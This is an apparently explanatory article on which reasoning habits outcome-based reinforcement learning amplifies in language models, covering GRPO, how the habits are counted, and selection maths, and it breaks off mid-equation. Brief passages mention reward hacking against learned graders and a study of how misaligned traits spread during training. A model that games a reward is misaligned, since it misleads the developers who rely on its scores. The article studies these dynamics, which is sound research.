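# Which reasoning behaviors outcome-based reinforcement learning amplifies in language models

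## Training a language model on right and wrong answers

Outcome-based reinforcement learning (outcome-based RL) trains a language model using feedback only on the end result. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. It is now the usual way to produce "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. As training goes on, the models check results more often, drop attempts that have gone wrong and name intermediate goals, although they are rewarded only for correct final answers.

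### Base models and reasoning traces

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, a model usually gives different responses when asked the same question twice. Outcome-based RL depends on this variation because it requires different responses to choose between.

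A *base model* is a language model that has learned only to predict text, before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. It makes a poor assistant. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that base models often respond to a bare question with badly formatted or nonsensical text, but that the same models solved hard problems when given enough tries.

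A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes before its final answer. Researchers began studying traces when they found that asking a large model for intermediate steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting, improved its arithmetic and symbolic reasoning. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading too much into the length of a trace, since a long one can be full of mistakes.

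Yue and colleagues print a reasoning trace in which Qwen2.5-7B, a base model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, starts over twice despite having had no reinforcement learning. The problem comes from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It gives how many of a town's 900 residents own each of four things, how many own exactly two and how many own exactly three, and asks how many own all four. The first attempt produces a negative number of residents, and the model writes that this is impossible and starts over. The second attempt ends in the equation 900 = 1924, so the model tries a different approach and gets 73, the correct answer. The researchers picked their examples by hand from 2,048 samples, so this output is hardly typical.

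### One round of training

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the model produces four responses. Two end in 408, one in 398 and one in 418. A checking program gives the two correct responses a score of 1 and the others 0. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that each token in the correct responses becomes slightly more probable in its context, and each token in the wrong ones becomes slightly less probable. The adjusted model then produces several responses to another question, and the process repeats. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems automatically, describes the same loop of sampling several solutions, scoring each one, and making the correct ones more likely and the rest less likely.

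Suppose one of the correct responses included the line "check: 408 ÷ 17 = 24". Training reinforces that line as strongly as the rest of the response. Whether such lines become common over thousands of questions depends on how often they appear in correct responses compared with wrong ones.

Real training runs differ from this mainly in scale. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million responses in total. The algorithm, GRPO, scores each response against the others for the same question, so a correct answer counts for more on a question the model usually gets wrong than on an easy one.

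The checker can be quite simple. For mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the known answer. For code, a program runs the submission against a set of test cases. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on training open language models, named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model trained on people's preferences between responses supplies the score. RLVR replaces that model with a checking function.

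Many training runs reward format as well as a correct final answer. DeepSeek's run gave the two rewards equal weight, and the model earned the format reward by placing its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The format reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues examined in their main comparison were rewarded only for correctness.

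### What the reward leaves ungraded

This procedure does not grade individual steps. Bista describes the difficulty as one of credit assignment, since a single reward at the end has to supervise every token before it. A trace with nine sound steps and a mistake in the last line scores 0, while one with a serious mistake in the middle still scores 1 if the final answer is right.

The AIME trace shows how easily that happens. In its third attempt, it gives 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 as 1924 instead of 2024, and 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Yue and colleagues present the trace as an example of correct reasoning, and a checker that looked only at the final answer, 73, would also mark it correct.

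A reward for the right final answer also rewards attempts that reach it by luck, through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the successful reasoning traces for the hardest problems their models could solve in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Fewer than 5% of attempts at these problems succeeded. The base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the model after RL had one for 23 of 25. These counts don't show how many of the other successful attempts were lucky.

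A *process reward* scores each intermediate step, which gives much more detailed feedback than scoring only the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two kinds of reward, explains that the grader is then usually another trained model, which can be biased or badly calibrated. Such a grader is also open to reward hacking, where the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well. DeepSeek-AI gave reward hacking as a reason for keeping learned graders out of its reasoning runs.

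An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so any change in the model's reasoning habits is a side effect. A habit such as checking can spread because it helps the model reach right answers, or because it happened to appear in the same traces as something that did. More checking would need no such explanation if a process reward had favored it.

### Learning from examples instead

The older way to teach a model to solve problems is to have it imitate solutions written by people. The model trains to predict each solution token by token, just as it once trained on ordinary text, so in a sense this method does grade the steps. DeepSeek-AI objects that human solutions are expensive to collect in quantity and carry human biases, and that a model that copies them can get no better than its examples. The company therefore skipped this stage in the experiment that made its method famous, on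 the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model tries. It formed that hypothesis before training, and the base model had already learned from a great deal of human writing.

*Rejection fine-tuning* falls between imitation and RL. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes it in three steps: sample several of the model's own responses to each question, keep only the correct ones, and train the model to imitate them. STaR, a closely related method from 2022, restarts training from the original model at each iteration instead of continuing from the latest one. It also shows the model the correct answer to difficult problems and asks for reasoning that leads there.

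In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own correct answers, achieved most of the accuracy gain that GRPO did. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical base model whose average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems started at 23.6%. Rejection fine-tuning raised it to 52.3% and GRPO to 56.3%. With two refinements borrowed from RL, rejection fine-tuning reached 56.1%. This refined version also learned faster than GRPO at first, before GRPO overtook it. On a small Llama model from Meta that had already been tuned to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 25.9% with plain rejection fine-tuning and to 28.4% with GRPO.

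Rejection fine-tuning and GRPO can reach similar accuracy while teaching different reasoning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared them on an artificial symbol-rewriting task in which a program could check every step. Both methods used the same supply of problems, number of samples per problem and reward, but rejection fine-tuning accumulated many more invalid shortcuts. Rejection fine-tuning copies a successful trace whole, including any invalid steps, so the two canceling mistakes in the AIME trace would enter the training set. GRPO would reinforce those mistakes in that trace too, but it also makes failed attempts at the same question less likely, and careless addition presumably appears in many of those.

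### Measuring success with one try or many

A model may solve a problem in one response and fail it in another, so the standard measure of its ability is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary average accuracy. A large *k* indicates how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case in which 50 of 200 samples for a problem are correct. Pass@1 is 50/200, or 0.25. Ten independent tries would all fail with probability 0.75 to the tenth power, about 0.06, which puts pass@10 at about 0.94. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this shortcut is slightly biased when the success rate is itself an estimate. Their alternative takes *n* samples, of which *c* are correct, and computes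 the fraction of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For the same 200 samples this gives 0.948. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Average pass@1 can combine very different success rates on individual problems. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their model, Codex, solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, for an average pass@1 of about 0.36. With 100 tries, the same model is practically certain to solve the first two and has about a 39% chance of solving the third, so pass@100 is about 0.8. On their full test of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

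RL can change pass@1 and pass@k by very different amounts. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, before and after training with GRPO. Pass@1 rose from 34.5% to 74.4%, while pass@256 rose only from 96.2% to 97.2%. The base model could already reach a correct answer to nearly every problem within 256 tries, and RL made it more likely to do so on the first. Pass@256 may overstate the model's ability, however, because a model can sometimes guess a short numerical answer in that many tries. Code that has to pass a full set of tests is much harder to guess.

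### How the question arose

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who publishes a yearly review of language models, dates the current wave of reasoning models to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a paper describing its training recipe. In one experiment, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it trained a base model with outcome-based RL without an imitation stage first. Pausing and reconsidering began to appear in the model's traces, and use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Other groups soon tried similar training on small open models, with uneven results. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of about the same size identically on a number puzzle, and one finished with roughly twice the accuracy of the other.

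Raschka (2025) reports in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that essentially every major developer released a reasoning model after DeepSeek's. It is hard to isolate the reward's effect in these commercial models because they go through several kinds of training. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they still rely heavily on RLHF alongside RLVR. Much of the research therefore starts from a base model and applies only outcome-based RL, so that a change in the reasoning traces has fewer possible causes.

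Those early reports raised three questions. The first is which habits become more common under this training and which become less common. The second is why the same training transforms one base model and barely helps another. The third is whether a model that ends up checking its work and starting over is using methods that people have always used, and that are common in the text it first learned from, or has arrived at something new.

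## How the behaviors are defined and counted

To show that a model checks its work more often after training, researchers have to define what counts as a check and then count checks across many traces. Gandhi and colleagues proposed looking for four behaviors: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. They chose these because each departs from the linear deduction that language models usually follow, and because all four are easy to identify in text. Several later papers used these four behaviors, often with changes, so two papers that both report a rise in "backtracking" may have counted different things.

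### The four behaviors in one trace

*Verification* means checking an intermediate or final result against the conditions of the problem. *Backtracking* means explicitly abandoning an approach and returning to an earlier point or trying another approach. *Subgoal setting* means naming an intermediate result to reach on the way to the answer. *Backward chaining* means working from the desired result back to what would produce it.

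All four behaviors arise naturally in Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used. The player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a few given numbers to reach a target. Here is an invented trace for the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 7 and the target 48.

| Line | Trace | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To reach 48 by multiplying by 3 at the end, I need 16 from the other numbers. | Backward chaining |
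| 2 | So first, let's make 16 from 4, 5 and 7. | Subgoal setting |
| 3 | 4 × 5 = 20, and 20 − 7 = 13. | None (forward calculation) |
| 4 | 13 is not 16. | Verification |
| 5 | Multiplying won't work here. I'll go back to 4, 5 and 7 and add them instead. | Backtracking |
| 6 | 4 + 5 + 7 = 16. | None (forward calculation) |
| 7 | Check: 3 × 16 = 48, and I've used each number once. | Verification |

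The behaviors in lines 4 and 5 often occur together, but either can occur alone. Line 7 is a check that succeeds, so the model doesn't drop its approach afterward. A model can also drop an approach without checking anything, for instance because the algebra is getting long.

Backward chaining requires a known target. Countdown provides one, but in most mathematics problems the target is the answer the model has to find. *AALC* (2025), a paper on shortening reasoning traces, therefore replaced backward chaining with "enumeration". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, kept backward chaining but considered it most applicable to multiple-choice questions, where the options serve as targets.

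### Close cases

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) give some of the clearest rules for doubtful cases in *Apriel-Reasoner*, a report on a model from the software company ServiceNow. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 split each trace into steps and give each step one of eight labels. Their instructions describe what does and does not qualify for a label.

A step counts as a check only if it tests something. If line 6 continued "so we have our 16", it would only repeat a result, and Pardinas and colleagues classify such repeats as "other". Under their rule, the classifier must also relabel any step whose conclusion already appears earlier in the trace, even if the step looks like verification. A successful check usually ends by confirming something the trace has already stated, so applying this rule literally would exclude many real checks.

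Backtracking is easy to confuse with moving on to the next candidate. A model might write "4 × 5 − 7 = 13, 4 × 7 − 5 = 23, 5 × 7 − 4 = 31" without commenting on the results. Pardinas and colleagues would not count that as backtracking, because they require the model to acknowledge a failure and then change direction. Other papers use looser definitions and classify the word "alternatively" differently. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists it as a sign of backtracking, while *ReflCtrl* (2025), a paper on controlling how often models reflect, treats it as a sign of reflection in general. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign of a separate behavior, "anticipation", which covers considering other possibilities. Their examples of anticipation include "Let's try a different approach", and one of their examples of backtracking ends "let's try another method", so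 a single sentence could easily count as both.

A subgoal names a result, as line 2 does, so a reader can tell whether the model reached it. A heading such as "Step 2: Combining the numbers" only describes the kind of work that follows. Pardinas and colleagues accept a subgoal only if the model states the target before working on it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate subgoal setting with "Step 1... Step 2...", which also matches an ordinary numbered layout. One solution in their paper has seven numbered headings, including "Variable Definitions". A classifier that followed their example could therefore find subgoal setting in that solution based only on its layout.

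### Counting words

The easiest method is to search for telltale words. *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a study of self-reflection, marks a response as reflective if it contains any of 17 terms, such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "try again". In DeepSeek-R1's outputs, "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the detected instances.

Keyword counts are easy to repeat, but they measure vocabulary. *ReflCtrl* uses four terms: "wait", "let me check", "double-check" and "alternatively". It prints a trace in which a small DeepSeek model works out how much a woman earns by selling her ducks' eggs, and the trace contains errors of both kinds:

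- The first "wait" introduces a sum the model hasn't done yet, 3 eggs plus 4 eggs. The keyword rule counts this as reflection although it checks nothing.
- The second "wait" comes with a promise to double-check, and the model does go back over its arithmetic. The rule is right here.
- The model then works through the whole problem again using letters for the quantities, and gets the same 18 dollars. This passage contains none of the four terms, so the rule misses it.

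### Asking a second model

The other method is to have a second language model read the trace. Gandhi and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, four questions about each trace, one per behavior. In each question they gave examples, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" for verification, and asked the model to count the distinct occurrences. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) uses similar wording for its counts.

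Such a classifier can recognize "Hold on, is that right?" as the start of a check and ignore a "wait" that no check follows. But its answers depend on its instructions. The *AALC* prompt includes the instruction to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which seems likely to raise the counts. Zhang and colleagues ask for "explicit or implicit" checks, so their classifier may count some that a stricter prompt would exclude.

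Keyword counts and classifier labels can give different results for the same training run. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) applied both to models whose training also encouraged short responses. The keywords became rarer per token as responses got shorter. Labels from GPT-4.1-mini showed that backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10%, but that verification stayed about level. Someone with only the keyword count might have concluded that the models were checking less.

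### Every occurrence, or once per response

Gandhi and colleagues report the average number of occurrences per response. Zhang and colleagues, who tested a training method they call Critique-GRPO, instead score each behavior 1 if it appears in a response, however many times, and 0 if it doesn't. They use GPT-4o to detect the original four behaviors plus two more, anticipation and summarization (taking stock of what is done and what comes next).

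Suppose ten responses contain one check each. The average is 1 per response, and 100% of responses contain a check. If one response instead contains ten checks and the other nine contain none, the average is still 1, but only 10% of responses contain a check. The average therefore can't show whether checking is common across responses or concentrated in a few. The yes-or-no score records only whether a response contains a check, so it wouldn't change if every response went from one check to six.

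The two papers also differ in which responses they examine. Gandhi and colleagues sampled from the model throughout training, so their counts show a trend. Zhang and colleagues took problems that the model had failed before RL and looked only at correct responses from the trained model. They call the share of these responses that contain a behavior its "contribution" to success. That name is too strong, because a behavior could score 100% and still appear just as often in wrong responses. They also give their classifier the correct answer, which may make it more likely to identify a useful check.

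### When responses get longer

Responses often get longer during outcome-based RL, which makes it hard to compare counts of a behavior before and after training. If a model makes 2 checks in a 500-token response before training and 6 checks in a 3,000-token response afterward, the number of checks per response triples but the number per token halves.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
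| Checks per response | 2 | 6 | Triples |
| Checks per 1,000 tokens | 4 | 2 | Halves |
| Response contains a check | Yes | Yes | None |

All three rows are accurate. The count per response measures how much checking the model does on a problem, while the density measures the share of its writing devoted to checking. Density is the better guide to whether the model has become more inclined to check at any given point. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) divides its keyword counts by total tokens to make responses of different lengths comparable.

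Scoring each response yes or no for a behavior still favors longer responses, because they have more chances to include the behavior at least once. If each stretch of 500 tokens has an independent 20% chance of containing a check, then 20% of 500-token responses will contain at least one. For 3,000-token responses, the share rises to 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, even though the rate of checking per token is the same.

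Responses can also grow longer for reasons that have little to do with better reasoning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that the standard GRPO formula penalizes a long wrong response less per token than a short one, which encourages wrong responses to grow. Longer responses could then contain more instances of "wait". Cutoffs lower the counts. Gandhi and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so their counts leave out anything a model would have written after that point. *From Emergence to Control* allowed more than 32,000 tokens to avoid losing late reflections.

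Pardinas and colleagues divide by steps instead of tokens. On competition problems, their model used about as many steps after training as before, but its correct responses used roughly 35% fewer tokens per step. If the number of checks had stayed the same, checks per step would have stayed about the same, while checks per token would have risen by about half. A weakness of counting by steps is that the result depends on where the classifier separates them. If it merged lines 1 and 2 of the invented trace, the combined step could have only one label, so either the backward chaining or the subgoal would not be counted.

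### Agreement with human readers

Simple agreement rates can make a counting method look better than it is. *ReflCtrl* compared its four-keyword rule with labels from another language model, Qwen3-32B, on 28,413 steps, and the two agreed on 87.3% of them. But most steps contain no reflection, so a rule that never flagged anything would have agreed on 82.7%. The keyword rule found only 59.0% of the steps that Qwen3-32B labeled as reflection, and Qwen3-32B had labeled only 64.8% of the steps the rule flagged. Part of this mismatch arose because Qwen3-32B labeled only the first step of each reflection, while the rule flagged every step with a keyword.

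Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the keyword rule, $p_o$ is 0.873 and $p_e$ is about 0.724, so kappa is about 0.54.

Language models do somewhat better when their labels are compared with people's. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators and a classifier agreed 89% of the time (kappa 0.65) on whether a trace contained verification, and 79% of the time on whether the verification was strong or weak. That distinction mattered because, for one model, QwQ-32B, 94.8% of the traces credited with verification relied on shallow reconsideration. The traces concerned moral dilemmas,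 where what counts as a check is less clear than in arithmetic.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) had three people label each of 84 passages with one of eight reasoning operations. GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 of them, or 76.2%, with a kappa of 0.715. The three people agreed only moderately, scoring 0.666 on a version of kappa for several labelers. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the categories themselves, and a better classifier would not remove it.

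The higher figures come from easier tests. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports 88.7% agreement with a human expert and a kappa of 0.81 on 1,000 steps, but these were all reflection steps, and the task was to sort them into types such as corrective and confirmatory. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.909 for its step labels. Its annotator corrected labels supplied by a model, and the paper warns that labeling from scratch would probably lower the score. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors*, three language models and a keyword rule agreed with one another on more than 85% of steps, but that is a raw rate, like the 87.3% above.

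Gandhi and colleagues do not report checking GPT-4o-mini's labels against human labels. GPT-4o-mini's task was also harder than that of the classifiers in these tests, because it had to find and count every occurrence of a behavior in a whole trace.

A counting method with a steady error can still show a trend. If it misses 40% of checks both before and after training, the count will still double when the number of checks does. But the count can mislead when training changes how a model words its checks. A keyword rule that catches 30% of checks before training and 90% afterward would show a threefold rise even if the model checked as often as before. A rule can also miss more checks after training, as when Qwen, late in the Countdown training, began trying one candidate after another without putting its checks into words.

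## How a reward for correct answers changes the frequency of a behavior

As a first approximation, outcome-based RL makes a behavior more common if it appears in a larger share of the correct responses to a question than of the wrong ones. How quickly this happens depends heavily on how often the model already uses the behavior, because training can only reinforce what the model produces. Simple mathematics explains both effects, as well as some cases in which useless habits become more common.

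### Comparing correct and wrong responses

GRPO gives each response a score, called its *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability. The advantage is the response's reward minus the average reward for all responses to the same question (the group), divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues use this definition to calculate how strongly training encourages or discourages a single behavior.

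Suppose a group has $G$ responses, of which $n$ are correct and earn a reward of 1. The average reward is $n/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(G-n)}/G$. Each correct response then has advantage $A^+$ and each wrong one $A^-$:

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}}$$

With 16 responses and 4 correct, these come to +1.73 and −0.58. Now suppose a behavior appears in $k^+$ of the correct responses and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of all the responses that contain it gives

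$$A^+k^+ + A^-k^- = \left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)\sqrt{n(G-n)}$$

The square root is positive, so the direction of the push depends only on the part in parentheses. This is the share of correct responses that contain the behavior minus the share of wrong responses that do, or the *contrast* for short. Here it is for three behaviors in an invented group of 16 responses:

| Behavior | In correct responses (of 4) | In wrong responses (of 12) | Contrast |
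|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 3 | 3 | 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50 |
| Backward chaining | 1 | 6 | 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 |
| Subgoal setting | 4 | 12 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Half of the responses that contain a check are wrong, but training still favors checking because only 1 of the 10 responses without a check is correct. Subgoal setting may be essential to solving the problem, but training neither favors nor discourages it because the group contains no response without it for comparison.

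The square root sets how much each question counts. For 16 responses, it is 8 when half are correct, 3.9 when one is correct, and 0 when all or none are. Questions that the model always or never solves therefore have no effect on any behavior, and a question with one correct response counts about half as much as an evenly split one. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the factor would be $n(G-n)/G$, and that fraction would be about a quarter.

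### What the contrast leaves out

Abdulsalam and colleagues present the formula as an argument about whether a behavior becomes more or less common, not as a full model of GRPO. Their derivation leaves out clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one batch (20% in their runs). It also leaves out the small penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model and GRPO's averaging over tokens, which can favor longer or shorter responses. The formula treats a behavior as either present or absent in a response, regardless of how often it occurs.

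The formula can also give a helpful behavior a negative contrast, because it compares whole responses, while a model backtracks at a particular point in a response. Suppose half of all attempts go wrong early on, and the model backtracks in half of those. The attempts that go wrong succeed 20% of the time with backtracking and 5% of the time without it. Attempts that start well succeed 80% of the time, and the model never backtracks in them. Responses with backtracking are then correct 20% of the time and the others 55% of the time, so backtracking has a negative contrast even though it makes an attempt that started badly four times as likely to succeed.

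*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) uses a standard result for how strongly training pushes a model toward or away from a choice, on average. The push is the product of three quantities: how often the model reaches the point where it makes the choice, how likely it is to make that choice there, and how much better the choice turns out than the model's average from that point. After a bad start, backtracking turns out better than carrying on, so training makes the model more likely to backtrack there. The total amount of backtracking might still fall if the model also learned to make fewer bad starts.

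### Why the starting frequency matters

The contrast can also be written in terms of how much a behavior improves accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of responses that contain the behavior, and let $D$ be the accuracy of those responses minus the accuracy of the rest. In the table, 6 of 16 responses contain a check. Half of those 6 are correct, compared with a tenth of the other 10, so $D$ is 0.4. The covariance between using the behavior and being correct is $p(1-p)D$. Abdulsalam and colleagues note that it has the same sign as the contrast.

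A toy model shows what this implies over a whole training run. It has a single adjustable parameter, a logit $\theta$, which sets the behavior's frequency through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Accuracy is some constant plus $Dp$. Training moves $\theta$ in the direction that improves accuracy, at a rate equal to the gradient:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = D\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

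The factor $p(1-p)$ enters twice. It enters first because training compares responses that show the behavior with responses that don't, and the two rarely occur together when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. It enters again because a given change in the logit barely changes a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

Solving the equation gives the time the behavior takes to grow from a starting frequency $p_0$ to 50%:

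$$T = \frac{1}{D}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

| Starting frequency | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5/*D* |
| 5% | 25/*D* |
| 1% | 108/*D* |
| 0.1% | 1,013/*D* |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. At low frequencies, a behavior that starts out ten times rarer takes almost ten times as long to reach 50%. A rare behavior can therefore take longer to get there than a common one that helps much less. A behavior that adds 40 percentage points to accuracy but starts at 0.1% takes about 2,530 units of time, while one that adds only 5 points but starts at 20% takes about 130.

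The equations describe an average over infinitely many samples, but real training uses far fewer. If a behavior occurs in 20% of responses, a group of 16 has a 97% chance of containing at least one example. If it occurs in 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. Even with 512 responses per training step, the number DeepSeek used, the rarer behavior would appear about once every two steps, and sometimes the response containing it would be wrong for other reasons. The Llama model in the Countdown experiments had this kind of disadvantage because it seldom used the four behaviors at first.

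### Practice, transfer and varied training

The toy model keeps $D$ fixed, but a language model can get better at using a behavior. Early checks may be careless and find few errors, while later ones may help much more. *Physics of RL*, a post about when models learn to reason about their own reward, analyzes a one-logit model that improves at solving problems both with and without a given reasoning pattern, and improves faster at whichever it does more often. A rare pattern therefore gets less practice as well as less reinforcement. But a pattern with no advantage at first can still take over if the model improves at it quickly enough.

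The post also models learning that carries over from one training environment to others. In its simulations, more varied training could make up for a low starting frequency, as long as the pattern was useful on average and carried over at least as well as narrower skills did. The author plotted the number of environments needed against the starting frequency on logarithmic scales and got close to a straight line. If the same holds for language models, algebra, geometry and programming problems would all reinforce checking, while a trick for one type of equation would be reinforced only by problems of that type. The author calls several assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at solving problems one way doesn't help with the other.

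Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during RL. Apollo is mainly concerned with misaligned traits, but the question of why a trait spreads also applies to a habit such as verification.

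The researchers report that experiments with several training setups and models confirmed the framework. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about why traits spread with measurements, so that developers can find and change the pressure behind an unwanted trait. Counting behaviors can't identify that pressure, because if checking doubles during training, the count doesn't show whether checking helped on those questions, carried over from others, or increased by chance.

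Carryover also happens between individual responses, because the same parameters produce all of them. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on models that collapse onto a few strategies, derives an equation in which the change in a response's probability is proportional to its current probability times a weighted sum of the advantages of sampled responses, including responses to other questions. The weights measure how much an update based on one response affects another. The equation also has two noise terms, one for the random choice of questions and one for the random sampling of responses. The one-logit toy model leaves out both the noise and the carryover.

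### Whether learning from failures sets GRPO apart

Rejection fine-tuning produces extra invalid shortcuts, which Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute to the method discarding failed responses. Without those responses, the training data can't show that a shortcut is just as common in failures as in successes.

But their own appendix shows that, averaged over endless samples, the two methods start out in the same direction. Write $\pi$ for the probability the model gives a response, $R$ for its reward and $q$ for the model's accuracy. The gradient of average reward, which basic RL follows, is

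$$\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log\pi] = q\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi \mid R=1]$$

The right-hand side is $q$ times the average gradient for imitating correct responses, so it points in the same direction as the first step of rejection fine-tuning. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the model's average score, doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so $\nabla\log\pi$ and any constant multiple of it average to zero.

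The invented group of 16 shows how imitation can use information about failures without training on them. Imitating the correct responses moves a behavior's frequency from its current value, $p$, toward its frequency among correct responses, $f^+$. If $f^-$ is its frequency among wrong responses, then $p = qf^+ + (1-q)f^-$, and so

$$f^+ - p = (1-q)(f^+ - f^-)$$

The right-hand side is the same contrast multiplied by a positive number. In the example, verification occurs in 75% of correct responses and 37.5% of all responses, so imitation makes it more common. Backward chaining occurs in 25% of correct responses and about 44% of all responses, so imitation makes it rarer, even though one of the imitated responses contains it. The frequency of subgoal setting doesn't change. GRPO would also make verification more common and backward chaining rarer, and leave subgoal setting unchanged.

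Any lasting difference must come from how real training departs from this average. One departure is that real groups are small, with only four responses each in the experiments of Abdulsalam and colleagues. Suppose all four are correct and one contains an invalid shortcut that the model uses 5% of the time. GRPO does nothing, because the group has no incorrect responses to compare with the correct ones. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate all four responses, and 25% of them contain the shortcut, so the shortcut becomes more common. Groups without the shortcut make it slightly rarer, and over infinitely many groups these effects would cancel. In a finite run they don't cancel exactly, and a shortcut that becomes more common by chance then appears in more of the responses the model imitates next.

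Repeated passes over the same data can make the problem worse. The two methods match only on the first step, before the model has changed. If a developer stores the correct responses and trains on them several times, each pass makes the stored shortcuts more likely, even after they have become more common than they were among the model's own correct responses. GRPO can also reuse a batch, but clipping limits the effect.

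Dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference even with unlimited samples, because it gives hard questions more weight. For example, a behavior might have an average contrast of +0.3 on questions where 1 response in 16 is correct, and −0.1 on questions where half are. With equal numbers of each kind of question, GRPO's weights give a total push of about +0.36. Without the division, the total is about −0.12, so the behavior would become rarer.

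The comparison by Abdulsalam and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because GRPO used failed responses and divided by the standard deviation, while rejection fine-tuning did neither. Their broader point, that selection within a group can suppress invalid steps, still fits their data. But discarding failures doesn't necessarily make a method much worse than GRPO, since the refined version of rejection fine-tuning that Xiong and colleagues tested came within 0.2 percentage points of it.

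### How useless habits grow

A habit that contributes nothing can become more common because it occurs alongside one that helps. Abdulsalam and colleagues call such habits "passengers". Suppose that four of the six responses with a check in the invented group, two correct and two wrong, introduce the check with "Hmm". The contrast for "Hmm" is 2/4 − 2/12, or +0.33, so GRPO makes the word more common. Yet responses with a check are correct half the time whether or not they contain "Hmm". GRPO can remove a passenger that is as common in wrong responses as in correct ones, but it can't separate two habits that nearly always occur together.

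Once every response contained a check, the contrast for "Hmm" would drop to zero, and training would no longer favor the word. The reward for correct answers would not make it rarer again, though a reward for brevity might.

Training can also strengthen an arbitrary preference between two equally good methods. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied a toy model that chooses among three options, two of which earn the same high reward. The more common of the two eventually takes over. Both have the same advantage, but the model uses one more often, so that one gets more reinforcement. In symbols, if the two have frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and both earn reward $r$ while the average is $\bar r$, then

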